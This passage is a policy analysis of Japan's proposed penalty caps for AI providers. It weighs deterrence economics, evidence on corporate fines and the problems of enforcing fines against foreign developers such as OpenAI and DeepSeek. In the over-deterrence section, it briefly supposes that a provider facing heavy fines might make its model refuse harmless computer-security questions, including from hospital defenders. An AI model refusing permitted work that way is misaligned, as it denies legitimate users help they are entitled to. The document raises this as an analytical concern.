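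**Suspending a service.** A hypothetical developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, of which 2%, or $1 billion, comes from Japan. The government orders it to suspend its Japanese service for 30 days. By disobeying, the developer keeps about $82 million in revenue, which is about 130 times Japan's cap and 3,900 times Korea's. Its gain is smaller than its revenue because running the service costs money, but even if it were certain to pay the fine, it would do better to disobey. A fine of $82 million, about 13 billion yen, would cancel the revenue if the state always collected it. If the state collected only half the time, the fine would have to be $164 million.

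The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion for this developer. If it were fined that amount, the expected fine would exceed the revenue even if the developer had only a 6% chance of paying.

**Filing a report.** The government orders the same developer to produce a safety report that costs $300,000 in staff time and testing. In this case, Japan's cap is large enough if the developer thinks p is above about 48%. Korea's cap is too small at any p, because even a certain fine of $21,000 is far less than the cost of the report.

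This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The Japanese penalty for refusing a report is unknown. If the Diet set the maximum at 500,000 yen, as the privacy law does for false reports, a fine that was certain to be imposed would equal only about 1% of the cost of the report. The developer may also worry about what the report would reveal. If it thinks an honest report would add a 1% chance of a 30-day suspension, it would lose another $822,000 on average by filing, which would raise the total cost of obeying to about $1.1 million, well above the cap. But refusing might make officials suspicious enough to suspend the service anyway, which would reduce the temptation to refuse.

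**Punishing a start-up.** If a Japanese start-up had annual revenue of 500 million yen, all from one AI service, the maximum fine would take a fifth of that revenue. At a profit margin of 10%, that is two years of profit. An order to suspend the service for 30 days would cost the start-up about 41 million yen in revenue, so the maximum fine would be enough to make it obey if p were above 41%. Korea's cap would be under 1% of the start-up's annual revenue and less than it would lose from the suspension.

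| Illustration | Most the company gains by disobeying | Fine needed if p is 1 | Fine needed if p is one half | Is Japan's cap enough? | Is Korea's cap enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, 30-day suspension | $82 million | $82 million | $164 million | No | No |
| Large developer, report costing $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | If p is above 48% | No |
| Start-up, 30-day suspension | $258,000 | $258,000 | $516,000 | If p is above 41% | No |

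If a suspension order lasts 30 days and the state always collects the fine, the reported cap of 100 million yen exceeds the revenue at stake only for a service that earns less than about 1.2 billion yen ($7.6 million) a year in Japan. The working group wants the law to cover powerful models with many Japanese users. Most of those would probably earn more than that, so the cap would mainly deter small companies, which the law is least likely to cover.

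### The caps measured against OpenAI's revenue

The developer in these examples is about the size of OpenAI, one of the two companies that *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* named as the apparent targets. OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The figure had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI's share of revenue from Japan is not public, so the 2% used above is an assumption.

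A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $95,000 a minute. Japan's reported cap equals six minutes and 36 seconds of that revenue, and South Korea's equals 13 seconds.

Annualized revenue is an informal measure. Companies usually calculate it by extending revenue from a recent period, which can be as short as a day, to a full year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own figure. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes the method as adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products. The precise figure makes little difference here, because even if OpenAI's true revenue were half as large, Japan's cap would equal less than a quarter of an hour of its revenue.

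A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, more than 200,000 times the Japanese cap. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a fine can't usefully exceed what the offender owns. That limit often matters for poor individuals, but for OpenAI the legal cap is far lower. Polinsky and Shavell observe that American fines for corporate health and safety violations are also often tiny compared with the company's assets. They cite a 1989 estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm, though it left out civil penalties, restitution and private lawsuits.

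Comparing a fine with minutes of revenue can mislead, because a company weighs the fine against the cost of avoiding it. In the report example, a company that earns $628,000 in seven minutes would still spend $300,000 to avoid a fine of that size. For the same reason, Becker argued that a fine should depend on the harm and the cost of enforcement, and not directly on the offender's income. Bentham, however, wanted fines to rise with the offender's fortune.

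For an order to suspend a service, the two views lead to similar fines, because the revenue from the service is close to what the company gains by disobeying. They differ more for an order to file a report, which may cost a large company no more than a small one. Becker's principle could be very hard on start-ups. If the start-up above ignored an order and caused the same expected harm as the provider with the unrepaired flaw, its fine would be $4.45 million, more than its annual revenue of about $3.1 million.

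### Profit, reputation and the usual fine

What a company gains by keeping its service running in Japan is its Japanese revenue minus the costs that a suspension would save, mainly the computing power for Japanese users. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its last quarter. It could still gain from keeping its service running in Japan, because a 30-day suspension there would not reduce its spending on research or on training new models.

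The cap fails to deter even if that gain is a very small part of revenue. In the suspension example, a fine of $628,000, even if certain to be imposed, would deter the developer only if it kept less than 0.8% of its Japanese revenue after those costs. If a service loses money on every user, its owner would save money by switching it off, but might still refuse in order to keep its customers. OpenAI, for example, has reasons to protect sales that bring in no immediate profit. It plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to Forlini, and slower revenue growth has already made it harder to raise money.

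However, a company that openly defies a safety order may lose more than the fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds lost reputation to the fine for this reason. In the suspension example, the developer would do better to obey if defiance cost it about $82 million in other business, or 8% of its annual Japanese revenue. A loss that large is plausible if Japanese banks and government offices are among its customers. The Indian formula multiplies the fine and the lost reputation by the same probability, but customers could leave as soon as they learned of the defiance, whether or not anyone collected the fine. Publishing the order might therefore deter the company more than the fine would.

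The prison term could also deter more than its place in a regulatory law suggests. A company can reimburse a manager for a fine, but it can't serve the manager's sentence. Polinsky and Shavell argue that prison can be useful when a company's own threats, such as dismissal or a lower salary, are too weak to control its employees. A manager in Tokyo who faced up to a year in prison might refuse to carry out a decision that made financial sense for the company, though a manager in San Francisco would have much less reason to worry.

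Companies also do not always make this calculation. Becker's model does not require perfect knowledge or instant arithmetic, and Polinsky and Shavell stress that behaviour depends on the probability and the fine as people perceive them. Nobody has yet been fined under the Japanese plan, so a legal department could easily misjudge both. The legal scholar Robert Cooter raises a different objection in his 1984 article "Prices and Sanctions", as summarised by the teaching website Living Economics. He argues that most people obey a reasonable legal standard backed by a reasonable penalty, and that the sudden jump in cost when they cross the line strengthens that habit. The choice of standard may therefore matter more than the exact penalty. If Cooter is right about companies too, many developers would obey a Japanese order that the formula predicts they will defy, though only evidence from real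 fines can show how many.

The cap is also a weaker deterrent than its size suggests, because courts usually reserve the maximum for the worst cases. F in the formula should therefore be the fine that the company expects. If Japanese courts typically imposed a quarter of the maximum, the expected fine would be 25 million yen, or $157,000. The developer would then save money by not filing the $300,000 report, even if it were certain to be fined. With that certainty, the usual fine would have to be at least 48% of the cap to make filing worthwhile.

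### How a fine can be too high

A very high fine can make companies too cautious, which economists call over-deterrence. Calandrillo (2012) argued that enormous punitive damages, imposed simply because conduct was morally offensive, can cause over-deterrence and raise prices. An AI provider facing a very high fine might make its model refuse to answer harmless questions about computer security, including those from people who defend hospital networks.

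Much of this danger comes from mistakes. Suppose a is the probability that a guilty company escapes punishment, and b the probability that an innocent one is punished. If officials examine every case, disobeying increases the expected penalty by only (1 − a − b) × F. When both probabilities are 20%, a fine of $628,000 deters only as much as a $377,000 fine that is always imposed correctly. Polinsky and Shavell point out that wrongful punishment weakens deterrence because a company that may be fined even if it obeys has less to gain from obeying. But a company that can choose how careful to be may take excessive precautions to reduce its risk of being wrongly punished.

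The size of the fine then matters even to careful companies. If a company that obeys an order still has a 5% chance of being wrongly punished, it would lose $31,400 on average under Japan's reported cap and $50 million under a cap of $1 billion. The larger amount is 5% of the large developer's Japanese revenue and would be a serious reason to withhold a new model from Japan.

The objection is much weaker when an order is clear. If the government tells a provider to switch off a function by 1 July, a court is unlikely to mistake compliance for a violation. The provider can avoid the fine by obeying, however high the maximum. Japan could therefore use larger fines more safely for precise orders than for a general duty to take adequate care.

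Clear orders can still be wrong. Officials might suspend a service for 30 days to prevent an expected harm of only $2 million, even though the suspension would cost the provider $82 million. A fine large enough to guarantee obedience would force the provider to obey the mistaken order, while a fine based on the harm would let it pay and continue operating. A quick court review before the fine applies would deal with bad orders without letting rich companies pay to ignore good ones.

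Polinsky and Shavell note that offenders may also work harder to avoid detection when penalties rise. A company that openly defies the law has little to hide, but a provider could conceal a serious incident that only it knows about. Suppose reporting an incident would cost the provider $300,000, and it thinks officials have a one-in-ten chance of discovering an incident it conceals. To deter concealment, the fine would have to exceed $3 million, nearly five times the reported cap, even if the state always collected it. If a higher fine led the provider to hide its records more carefully, the fine needed to deter it would rise further.

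A discount for companies that report their own violations would help. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, offenders face a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection, so the expected penalty is $100. If the state lowers the fine to $99 for offenders who report themselves, they will report, and the law will deter almost as well as before. The Diet could offer AI providers a similar discount for reporting incidents promptly.

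Deterrence depends on the differences between penalties as well as their size. Polinsky and Shavell use the term "marginal deterrence" for giving offenders a reason to choose a less harmful violation over a worse one. If Japan applied the same 100 million yen cap to failing to file a report and to refusing to suspend a dangerous service, the fine would be too low for the refusal, where the gain is greatest. Raising the cap for both could expose a company to a ruinous fine for a missing report. A higher cap only for defying a suspension order would avoid that problem.

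## Whether small fines change what companies do

The deterrence formula assumes that a company obeys an order only when obeying costs less than the expected penalty. If large developers usually obey for other reasons, a cap of 100 million yen could be enough, and a much higher cap might do more harm than good.

### The case for a modest cap

Nobody in Japan seems to have publicly defended the figure of 100 million yen, which Faisal reported only on 29 November. But the wider debate over the law contains most of the arguments a defender would need:

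- Large developers obey clear government orders, because open defiance is bad for business whatever the fine.
- Publishing a company's name hurts it more than the fine does.
- Japanese officials already get results through guidance and need a fine only as a last resort.
- Heavy penalties burden domestic companies and discourage foreign ones from investing or releasing new models in Japan.

Members of the working group came closest to the last argument when they warned at their first meeting that unclear rules make companies hold back. One also objected to using AI law to deal with every kind of risk. The minutes are anonymous, so we can't tell whether Miho Naganuma, the Keidanren representative whom 日本時事新聞 lists as a member, made either point. The argument about guidance follows from the account by Wang and Yokoyama.

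The critics include the members who wanted the group to consider direct penalties; Anthropic Japan, which called voluntary efforts insufficient; and Uga, who thought indirect penalties under the privacy law had deterred too little. They mostly disagree with the defenders about when the state should punish a company, and say little about how large the fine should be. The evidence on the size of fines comes from outside Japan and mostly from outside AI.

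### A small fine that made parents later

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait when they were late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

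| Average late collections per centre each week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that parents learned from the fine what the centre would do about lateness. The contract had not mentioned lateness, so parents had avoided being late too often in case the centre did something serious, such as excluding their child. Once the centre set a fine, they had reason to think this was the worst that could happen.

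A low cap could give AI developers similar information. A company that ignores the Japanese government now does not know how officials will respond, and it may fear worse than they would actually do. If the law set a maximum of 100 million yen, the company would know the largest fine it could face for defiance. The day-care fine was also small, at about 0.18% of average gross monthly pay in Israel, but Japan's cap would be only about 0.015% of a month's revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion. Parents also knew the centre would notice if they were late, just as a developer knows officials will notice if it openly defies an order.

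The comparison is weaker in other ways. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine let them pay for the extra time. A large company's lawyers probably weigh costs and risks already, so there is less goodwill for a fine to destroy. A criminal conviction is also more serious than a charge added to a monthly bill, and the Japanese government could follow one order with another. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they accept that a very large one would probably have stopped the lateness.

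Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the design of the fine. In a later online survey about the day-care situation, a fine made respondents less willing to be late, although the survey did not measure actual behaviour. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied a real fine in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French city with 32 municipal after-school centres. Late collections fell from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the fine began.

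Asnières had already been sending a reminder letter to every late parent, so it added the fine to something like administrative guidance. It also consulted parents, explained how lateness affected the staff, and based the fine on the length of the delay and the family's income. In extreme cases it could exclude the child. Deschamps and Pénin attribute the improvement to this combination, but a comparison of two years in one city can't show which part mattered or rule out other causes.

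Japan's reported fine is closer to Haifa's, because its maximum does not rise with income or the length of the delay. Accounts of the November outline also do not mention a last resort comparable to exclusion, such as a power to block a service.

### Modest fines on American paper mills

Paper mills are a better comparison than parents because they are businesses that are regularly inspected. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) used monthly pollution records for 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Regulators recorded 423 violations of the limits for two common water pollutants but imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

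An additional fine reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the reduction came from other mills, which responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward conclude that managers watched how the regulator treated neighbouring mills and revised their view of how strict it was. In the second year, the reduction shrank to about 27%.

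The amount mattered much less. A fine that was 1% larger reduced violations by a further 0.11%. At that rate, doubling a fine would reduce violations by about 7%. Multiplying it by 30, roughly the ratio of Japan's cap to Korea's, would reduce them by about 31%. This calculation is rough, but the mills' fines ranged from $500 to $600,000, a range that includes Korea's cap and nearly reaches Japan's.

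These results support the case for the modest cap. A regulator that imposes small fines may achieve more than one that threatens huge fines and never imposes them. Officials may hesitate over large fines because of the difficulties they bring. In conversations reported in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018), regulators said that the legal, administrative and political burdens of a penalty rise with its size. Japanese prosecutors might be more willing to seek 100 million yen from an American developer than a sum that could start a trade dispute.

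However, the later paper also gives a reason for a high cap. Shimshack and Ward found that the same enforcement effort prevented ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at factories that seldom broke the rules. The threat of penalties took less effort to maintain against those factories because regulators rarely had to carry it out, not because the factories were more sensitive to penalties. If large AI developers nearly always obey orders, as defenders of a modest cap believe, Japan could threaten them with a large fine with little effort.

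S. L. Stafford found that hazardous-waste violations fell after a rule change raised the maximum penalty, according to Shimshack and Ward's 2005 paper. Stafford had no data on the fines that regulators actually imposed, so the higher limit may have worked as a signal that enforcement was becoming stricter. A higher cap in Japan might send the same signal, at least for a while.

The evidence from the mills gives less support for relying on guidance. Regulators took 44 formal actions against the mills that did not include a fine, mostly administrative orders, notices of noncompliance and consent orders. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect of these actions on compliance, either at the mill concerned or at others. Warnings from Japanese ministries may be more effective because of the ministries' close ties to domestic business, but a developer in San Francisco is in much the same position as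 the mills.

The mills could usually improve compliance quickly and cheaply through better training, maintenance and operation. Filing a report is similarly quick and cheap for a large developer, so a modest fine could work there too. Suspending a popular service is far more expensive, and the mill data do not show that a company would give up tens of millions of dollars to avoid a $48,000 fine.

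A few AI providers would also have fewer examples to learn from than the 217 mills, which had monthly limits. All the providers would notice the first Japanese fine. If the fined company paid the maximum and kept defying the order, the others would conclude that they could do the same.

### When publicity costs more than the fine

Companies can lose much more from having their misconduct exposed than from the penalty. Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues studied 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misleading financial statements between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. According to a University of Washington summary of the research, the damage to reputation was more than 7.5 times that. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Expected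 legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the additional loss, and lost reputation for $2.71.

American cases often unfold over years, with the investigation, verdict and fine announced separately, so it can be hard to tell which news moved the share price. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided much of this problem by using British cases from 2001 to January 2011. British regulators then normally kept an investigation secret until they had decided on the penalty, and private lawsuits rarely followed. The researchers started with 83 announcements about listed companies or their subsidiaries and removed those with leaks, other company news or unclear compensation, which left 40.

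On average, the companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times the financial penalties, and the loss did not depend on the size of the penalty. These results support the view that news of a small fine can badly hurt a company. However, because the loss did not rise with the penalty, multiplying Japan's cap by nine would not predict what a developer would lose.

That support disappears when the victims did not trade with the company. Share prices fell if the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but not if it had harmed outsiders, such as the victims of money laundering. Customers who have been cheated may leave and warn others, but they may see no reason to do either if their bank handled someone else's dirty money.

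Many victims of the attacks that the working group wants to prevent would have no dealings with the AI provider. For example, hackers may use a chatbot to shut down a hospital that has never used it. Publicity may therefore do the least to deter the harms that the Japanese amendment targets. For the same reason, Armour, Mayer and Polo argued in a VoxEU column that financial regulators should impose much greater penalties when the victims are third parties.

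The British study also found smaller reputational losses at larger companies, which is another reason to doubt that naming alone would restrain the biggest AI developers. OpenAI's shares do not yet trade publicly, so there would be no daily share price in which to see the damage, although its investors and lenders would still read the news.

Public naming could have more effect on business customers. A Japanese bank that uses a model to write software might reconsider if the government announced that the provider had refused to fix a security flaw, because the bank would have to answer to its own regulator. The government would need to identify the product and the flaw. If it said only that a company had failed to follow a recommendation, customers would have too little information to make them leave.

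### Evidence from privacy fines and wider reviews

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows much larger fines than Japan's, up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2025*, from the law firm CMS, says that fines on this scale have raised awareness and encouraged companies to comply, but can also cause fear and reluctance. This is the judgment of practitioners rather than a measurement, and law firms earn money from advising companies on compliance.

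After 25 announcements of GDPR fines, share prices fell by an average of about 1% within a few days, and most of the companies lost far more in market value than the amount of the fine. Research on fines above one million euros found that companies' reactions varied widely. Privacy violations usually harm a company's own users, so these losses fit the British pattern and are weak evidence about an AI provider whose model harms strangers.

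Large fines can also go unpaid. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* reports that Ireland's regulator had imposed more than 4 billion euros in fines on large technology companies since May 2018 and received only 20 million, about 0.5%. Many companies appeal, as TikTok did against a fine of 530 million euros. With a modest cap, companies might pay 100 million yen without a long court case, but those that pay quickly because the amount is trivial have little reason to change their behaviour.

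Broader reviews do not clearly support either side on the size of fines. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed 106 studies of legal and administrative attempts to prevent corporate offences. The results for punitive sanctions, including fines, arrest and the likelihood of prosecution, were too mixed to support a conclusion. New or changed laws had a small deterrent effect on companies, and combinations of measures had a small but consistent one. The evidence was of low quality, and older studies, which may have had weaker designs, were more likely to find an effect.

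Two years later, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policies such as inspections significantly deterred companies, and not in every kind of study. Combinations of measures again deterred companies more consistently. Schell-Busey and colleagues suggest regular inspections with some cooperation or education for the industry, and say that a mixture of measures would probably be most effective.

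Japan already plans such a mixture, if the reports are right. The reviews are therefore a reason for the Diet to make sure the government has enough inspectors before debating the cap. But the reviews cover many industries and offences, and an average across them can't show whether a $628,000 fine would make a developer suspend a service worth $82 million.

### What AI developers have done without a large fine

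There is little direct evidence on AI companies, but some of it supports the modest cap. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy commission raised concerns about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Without waiting for a fine or a binding order, the company suspended new downloads in Korea on the commission's recommendation, changed how it handled personal data, and restored the app in April.

DeepSeek had reacted differently in Italy weeks earlier, telling the privacy regulator that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Italy and South Korea could both base privacy penalties on a company's revenue, so the size of the penalty does not explain the difference. The Korean recommendation also worked with the support of a strong law, and Article 16 offers less support than that.

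Companies have complied less consistently where they faced no penalty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. Most of the large American companies published a framework by early 2025, but xAI released only a draft, missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version, and published one in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later.

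Developers also differed in how much of the EU's voluntary code of practice they accepted in the summer of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code helps companies show that they meet legal duties backed by large fines, so the companies that signed had a legal reason to do so as well as goodwill. Responses to Japan's Article 16 inquiries were similarly mixed, with some unnamed businesses not cooperating.

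California's AI law, which caps fines at $1 million, is the closest test of a cap like Japan's. In December 2025, Anthropic published the safety framework that the law requires, before the duty took effect. But the company had supported the law and had voluntarily published a similar policy for years, so the fine may have made no difference. Writing down existing practices also costs a company much less than withdrawing a product.

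The social network X made a more costly change in January 2026, after users of its chatbot, Grok, made sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, and X restricted the image function. Japan's Cabinet Office also questioned X, but so many governments were acting at once that nobody can say what Japan's guidance contributed. The threat of losing access to whole countries probably mattered more to X than any fine near 100 million yen.

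None of these companies openly defied a final order and then paid a small fine. A large developer may still obey such an order in Japan at once, as defenders of the modest cap expect. But developers did the most in cases where their access to a market was threatened or they could have faced large penalties.

### Would a higher cap hurt investment and domestic companies?

Strict regulation can drive business elsewhere. Shimshack and Ward's 2005 paper cites studies which found that American companies placed less of their production in states with stricter environmental rules, and that steel mills likely to face heavy enforcement were more likely to close. An AI developer can leave a market more easily than a steel company can move a mill, because it can withhold a new model. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU.

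Those studies measured how strict regulation and enforcement were in general, not the maximum fine. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, a concern that members of Japan's working group share. The Diet could address this concern under any cap by setting a clear performance threshold and requiring precise orders, since a developer that obeys has little to fear from a high maximum.

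The concern about small domestic companies is more serious, though the Diet could address it by setting a higher cap only for the largest providers. A low cap for everyone protects the few Japanese providers that might qualify, but it also protects foreign developers thousands of times their size.

Weak enforcement may even slow AI adoption, which the government wants to encourage. In surveys described by KeAi Publishing, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on tests of AI knowledge but had the least confidence in their own understanding. Wang and Yokoyama conclude that people are reluctant to adopt AI mainly because they don't trust it. A penalty that the public considers serious might increase that trust, though the surveys did not ask about fines.

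## Enforcing a fine against a developer abroad

Deterrence depends partly on the chance that a company will pay a fine once the government detects a violation. That chance is high for a Japanese company, since prosecutors can question its managers and seize money from its bank accounts. A developer with no staff or property in Japan could ignore the Japanese government's letters, so a cap of 10 billion yen might deter it no better than a cap of 100 million yen.

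The working group knows about this problem but has not published an answer. In its report on the 11 November meeting, 日本時事新聞 said the group still had to discuss how to make foreign providers comply. Kyodo added that protecting Japanese users would become a pressing issue if the law covered American developers. The draft framework a week later covered foreign services but did not specify what Japan would do if a foreign provider refused to obey.

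### Jurisdiction and delivery of an order

A Japanese court would probably accept that the law can cover a foreign provider. In 2017 the Supreme Court upheld a surcharge of about 1.37 billion yen on a Malaysian subsidiary of Samsung SDI for its part in a television-tube cartel. The cartel had sold the tubes to factories in Southeast Asia, but Japanese television makers owned the factories and had negotiated the purchases.

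Japan's privacy law is a closer model. Until April 2022, the privacy regulator could only give foreign companies advice or recommendations. An amendment then let it demand reports from them and issue orders, with criminal penalties for disobedience.

The AI bill should state that its offences apply to conduct abroad. Japan's Penal Code mainly covers crimes committed in Japan, and a company that ignored an order could argue that it made that decision in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Prosecutors could reply that the company had failed to perform a duty to users in Japan, but one sentence in the statute would avoid the dispute.

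Delivering the order is harder. The government can't fairly punish a company for defying an order it never formally received. Japanese officials have no right to carry out official acts in another country, so they need the company's consent, the foreign government's help or somebody in Japan who can accept documents for the company. The Hague convention on serving legal papers abroad, to which Japan, the United States and China all belong, covers only civil and commercial cases.

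The Japan Fair Trade Commission met this obstacle in 2008, when it ordered the mining company BHP Billiton to supply information about a planned takeover of its rival Rio Tinto. BHP Billiton would not accept the document, even from a Japanese consulate in Australia. The commission finally posted a public notice, which counts as delivery to a company abroad after six weeks. That delay was tolerable in a merger review, but it would be much more serious if criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals.

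### Inspections and trials

Faisal reports that officials could inspect a provider's premises. Japanese inspectors could enter an office in Tokyo, but they would need American permission to search a laboratory in California. If the Tokyo office mainly handles sales and support, the inspectors would find few of the test results, logs and engineers they need. They could instead demand documents, and the AI Safety Institute could test a model through the interface that customers use.

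Japan's ability to demand documents from foreign developers is also limited. The digital trade agreement that Japan and the United States signed in 2019 generally stops either government from requiring access to source code as a condition of selling software. It makes an exception for a specific investigation or inspection, so a demand after a particular incident would be easier to defend than a routine disclosure requirement. DeepSeek might be unable to comply with a Japanese demand without breaking Chinese law, because China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval.

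A prosecution could fail at several points:

- A fine of more than 1 million yen requires a full trial, because that is the limit for Japan's simplified written procedure.
- The company must receive the indictment within two months, or the case lapses. A public notice does not count as delivery in a criminal case.
- If the company sends nobody to court, the trial generally cannot open.
- Prosecutors must show that a director or employee committed the offence, since the dual punishment provision makes the company liable for that person's conduct. The person who decided to ignore the order may never have been to Japan.

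A treaty in force since 2006 lets Japanese prosecutors ask for American help with evidence and documents. The United States can refuse some requests if the conduct would not be a crime under American law, and disobeying a Japanese order about AI probably would not be one.

Extradition looks impossible if Faisal's account of the prison term is correct. The treaty between the two countries covers only offences that carry more than one year in prison, and the reported maximum is exactly one year. Japan has no extradition treaty with China. A manager abroad who ignored an order could therefore avoid arrest by staying out of Japan, although that would be a real inconvenience for anyone running a business in Asia.

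### Why foreign courts do not collect criminal fines

If the court convicted the company and the company did not pay the fine, Japan could not ordinarily get a California court to seize the money. US Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

The rule treats private debts differently from punishments. If a Japanese bank wins compensation for a broken contract, a foreign court that helps it collect is settling a dispute between two parties. A criminal fine goes to the Japanese state, so a foreign court that collected it would be using its own government's power to carry out another government's punishment. Judges would also have to decide which foreign criminal laws deserved enforcement, a question they prefer to leave to diplomats.

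Japanese courts take a similar view. In 1997 the Supreme Court refused to enforce $1.125 million in punitive damages from a California judgment because the award was meant to punish and deter. Governments can agree to collect one another's financial penalties, as EU members do, but Japan has no such arrangement with the United States or China. Replacing the criminal fine with a surcharge would probably not help, since a foreign court could treat a surcharge as a punishment too.

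Payment therefore depends on whether the company has assets in Japan or wants to do business there. Prosecutors can try to collect the fine from its Japanese bank accounts and property, and from money that Japanese customers owe it. A local subsidiary is a separate legal person, so prosecutors cannot automatically use its cash to pay its parent's fine. But the state could seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary. A company with nothing to seize may still pay so that it can keep selling in Japan.

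### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compared with DeepSeek

Google is the easiest of the four developers to reach because it has a large office in Tokyo and a data centre in Chiba prefecture. OpenAI opened a Tokyo office in April 2024 and Anthropic opened one in October 2025, and both sell to Japanese businesses. Collecting a fine from these three is unlikely to be the main difficulty, as they would probably pay 100 million yen without contesting it.

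DeepSeek has no known office in Japan, so it could leave a fine unpaid with little immediate consequence. But it responds to some foreign regulators. Although it had rejected the Italian regulator's authority, it appointed a representative in South Korea in February 2025, days before it suspended downloads there.

DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so an order to the company would not affect copies that other people already run. In January 2025 the Japanese company CyberAgent released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had trained further in Japanese. If such a model had a dangerous flaw, DeepSeek could fix its own app, but the copies would keep the flaw.

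Japanese courts can easily enforce orders against a Japanese company that hosts such a copy. According to 日本時事新聞, the working group is cautious about placing full duties on such companies only when the law has already secured the AI's safety upstream. That is not the case for a model whose developer ignores Japanese orders, so the Diet could make the host responsible for it. The host might be less able than DeepSeek to repair the model, but it could add filters or stop offering it. But nobody could serve an order on the unknown number of people who run the model on their own computers.

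### 4chan has not paid Ofcom

Britain has tested fines on foreign websites more than almost any other country. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, reports that by October Ofcom, the communications regulator, had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount.

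Griffiths, who directs Ofcom's online safety work, said most early cases involved small services based overseas. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can obtain a court judgment and send bailiffs. If the company has none there, Ofcom may need foreign police and private specialists to find assets and people to pursue. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where company registers contain little information. Griffiths thinks larger firms are more likely to pay, and to have British assets if they don't.

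The American message board 4chan is the best-known case. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring a request for information, and another £520,000 in 2026, slightly more than Japan's reported cap. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*, Ofcom has renewed its demand for the larger sum, and 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated hamster.

4chan had also sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. The court dismissed the case, but *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes passages from the opinion that favour 4chan. 4chan says it has no presence abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to collect in the United States. The court noted that American judges generally reject foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and are "not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments" in any case. These remarks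 do not bind other courts, and Byrne chose them as 4chan's advocate. However, they are consistent with the 1825 rule, and a Japanese criminal fine would be easier to classify as penal than Ofcom's civil one.

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October 2026 that Ofcom might eventually have to accept that it could not recover some of the money it was owed in fines. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a political blog's report from the same hearing that four sites had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged.

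Some providers changed their behaviour without paying. In September, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had fined a pornography provider £700,000, plus £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and that the provider had introduced age checks. The provider cannot have paid in full by the time of Griffiths's letter, because Ofcom had by then collected only £135,000 from all providers.

Byrne also writes that Ofcom has sent orders to roughly 200 American platforms and that only four, all Byrne's clients, refused. If so, open defiance is unusual even among companies that Ofcom would struggle to reach. Many may have found it cheaper to block British visitors or add a check than to argue. An AI developer asked for a cheap safeguard might make the same choice.

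### Clearview AI's fines and Brazil's suspension of X

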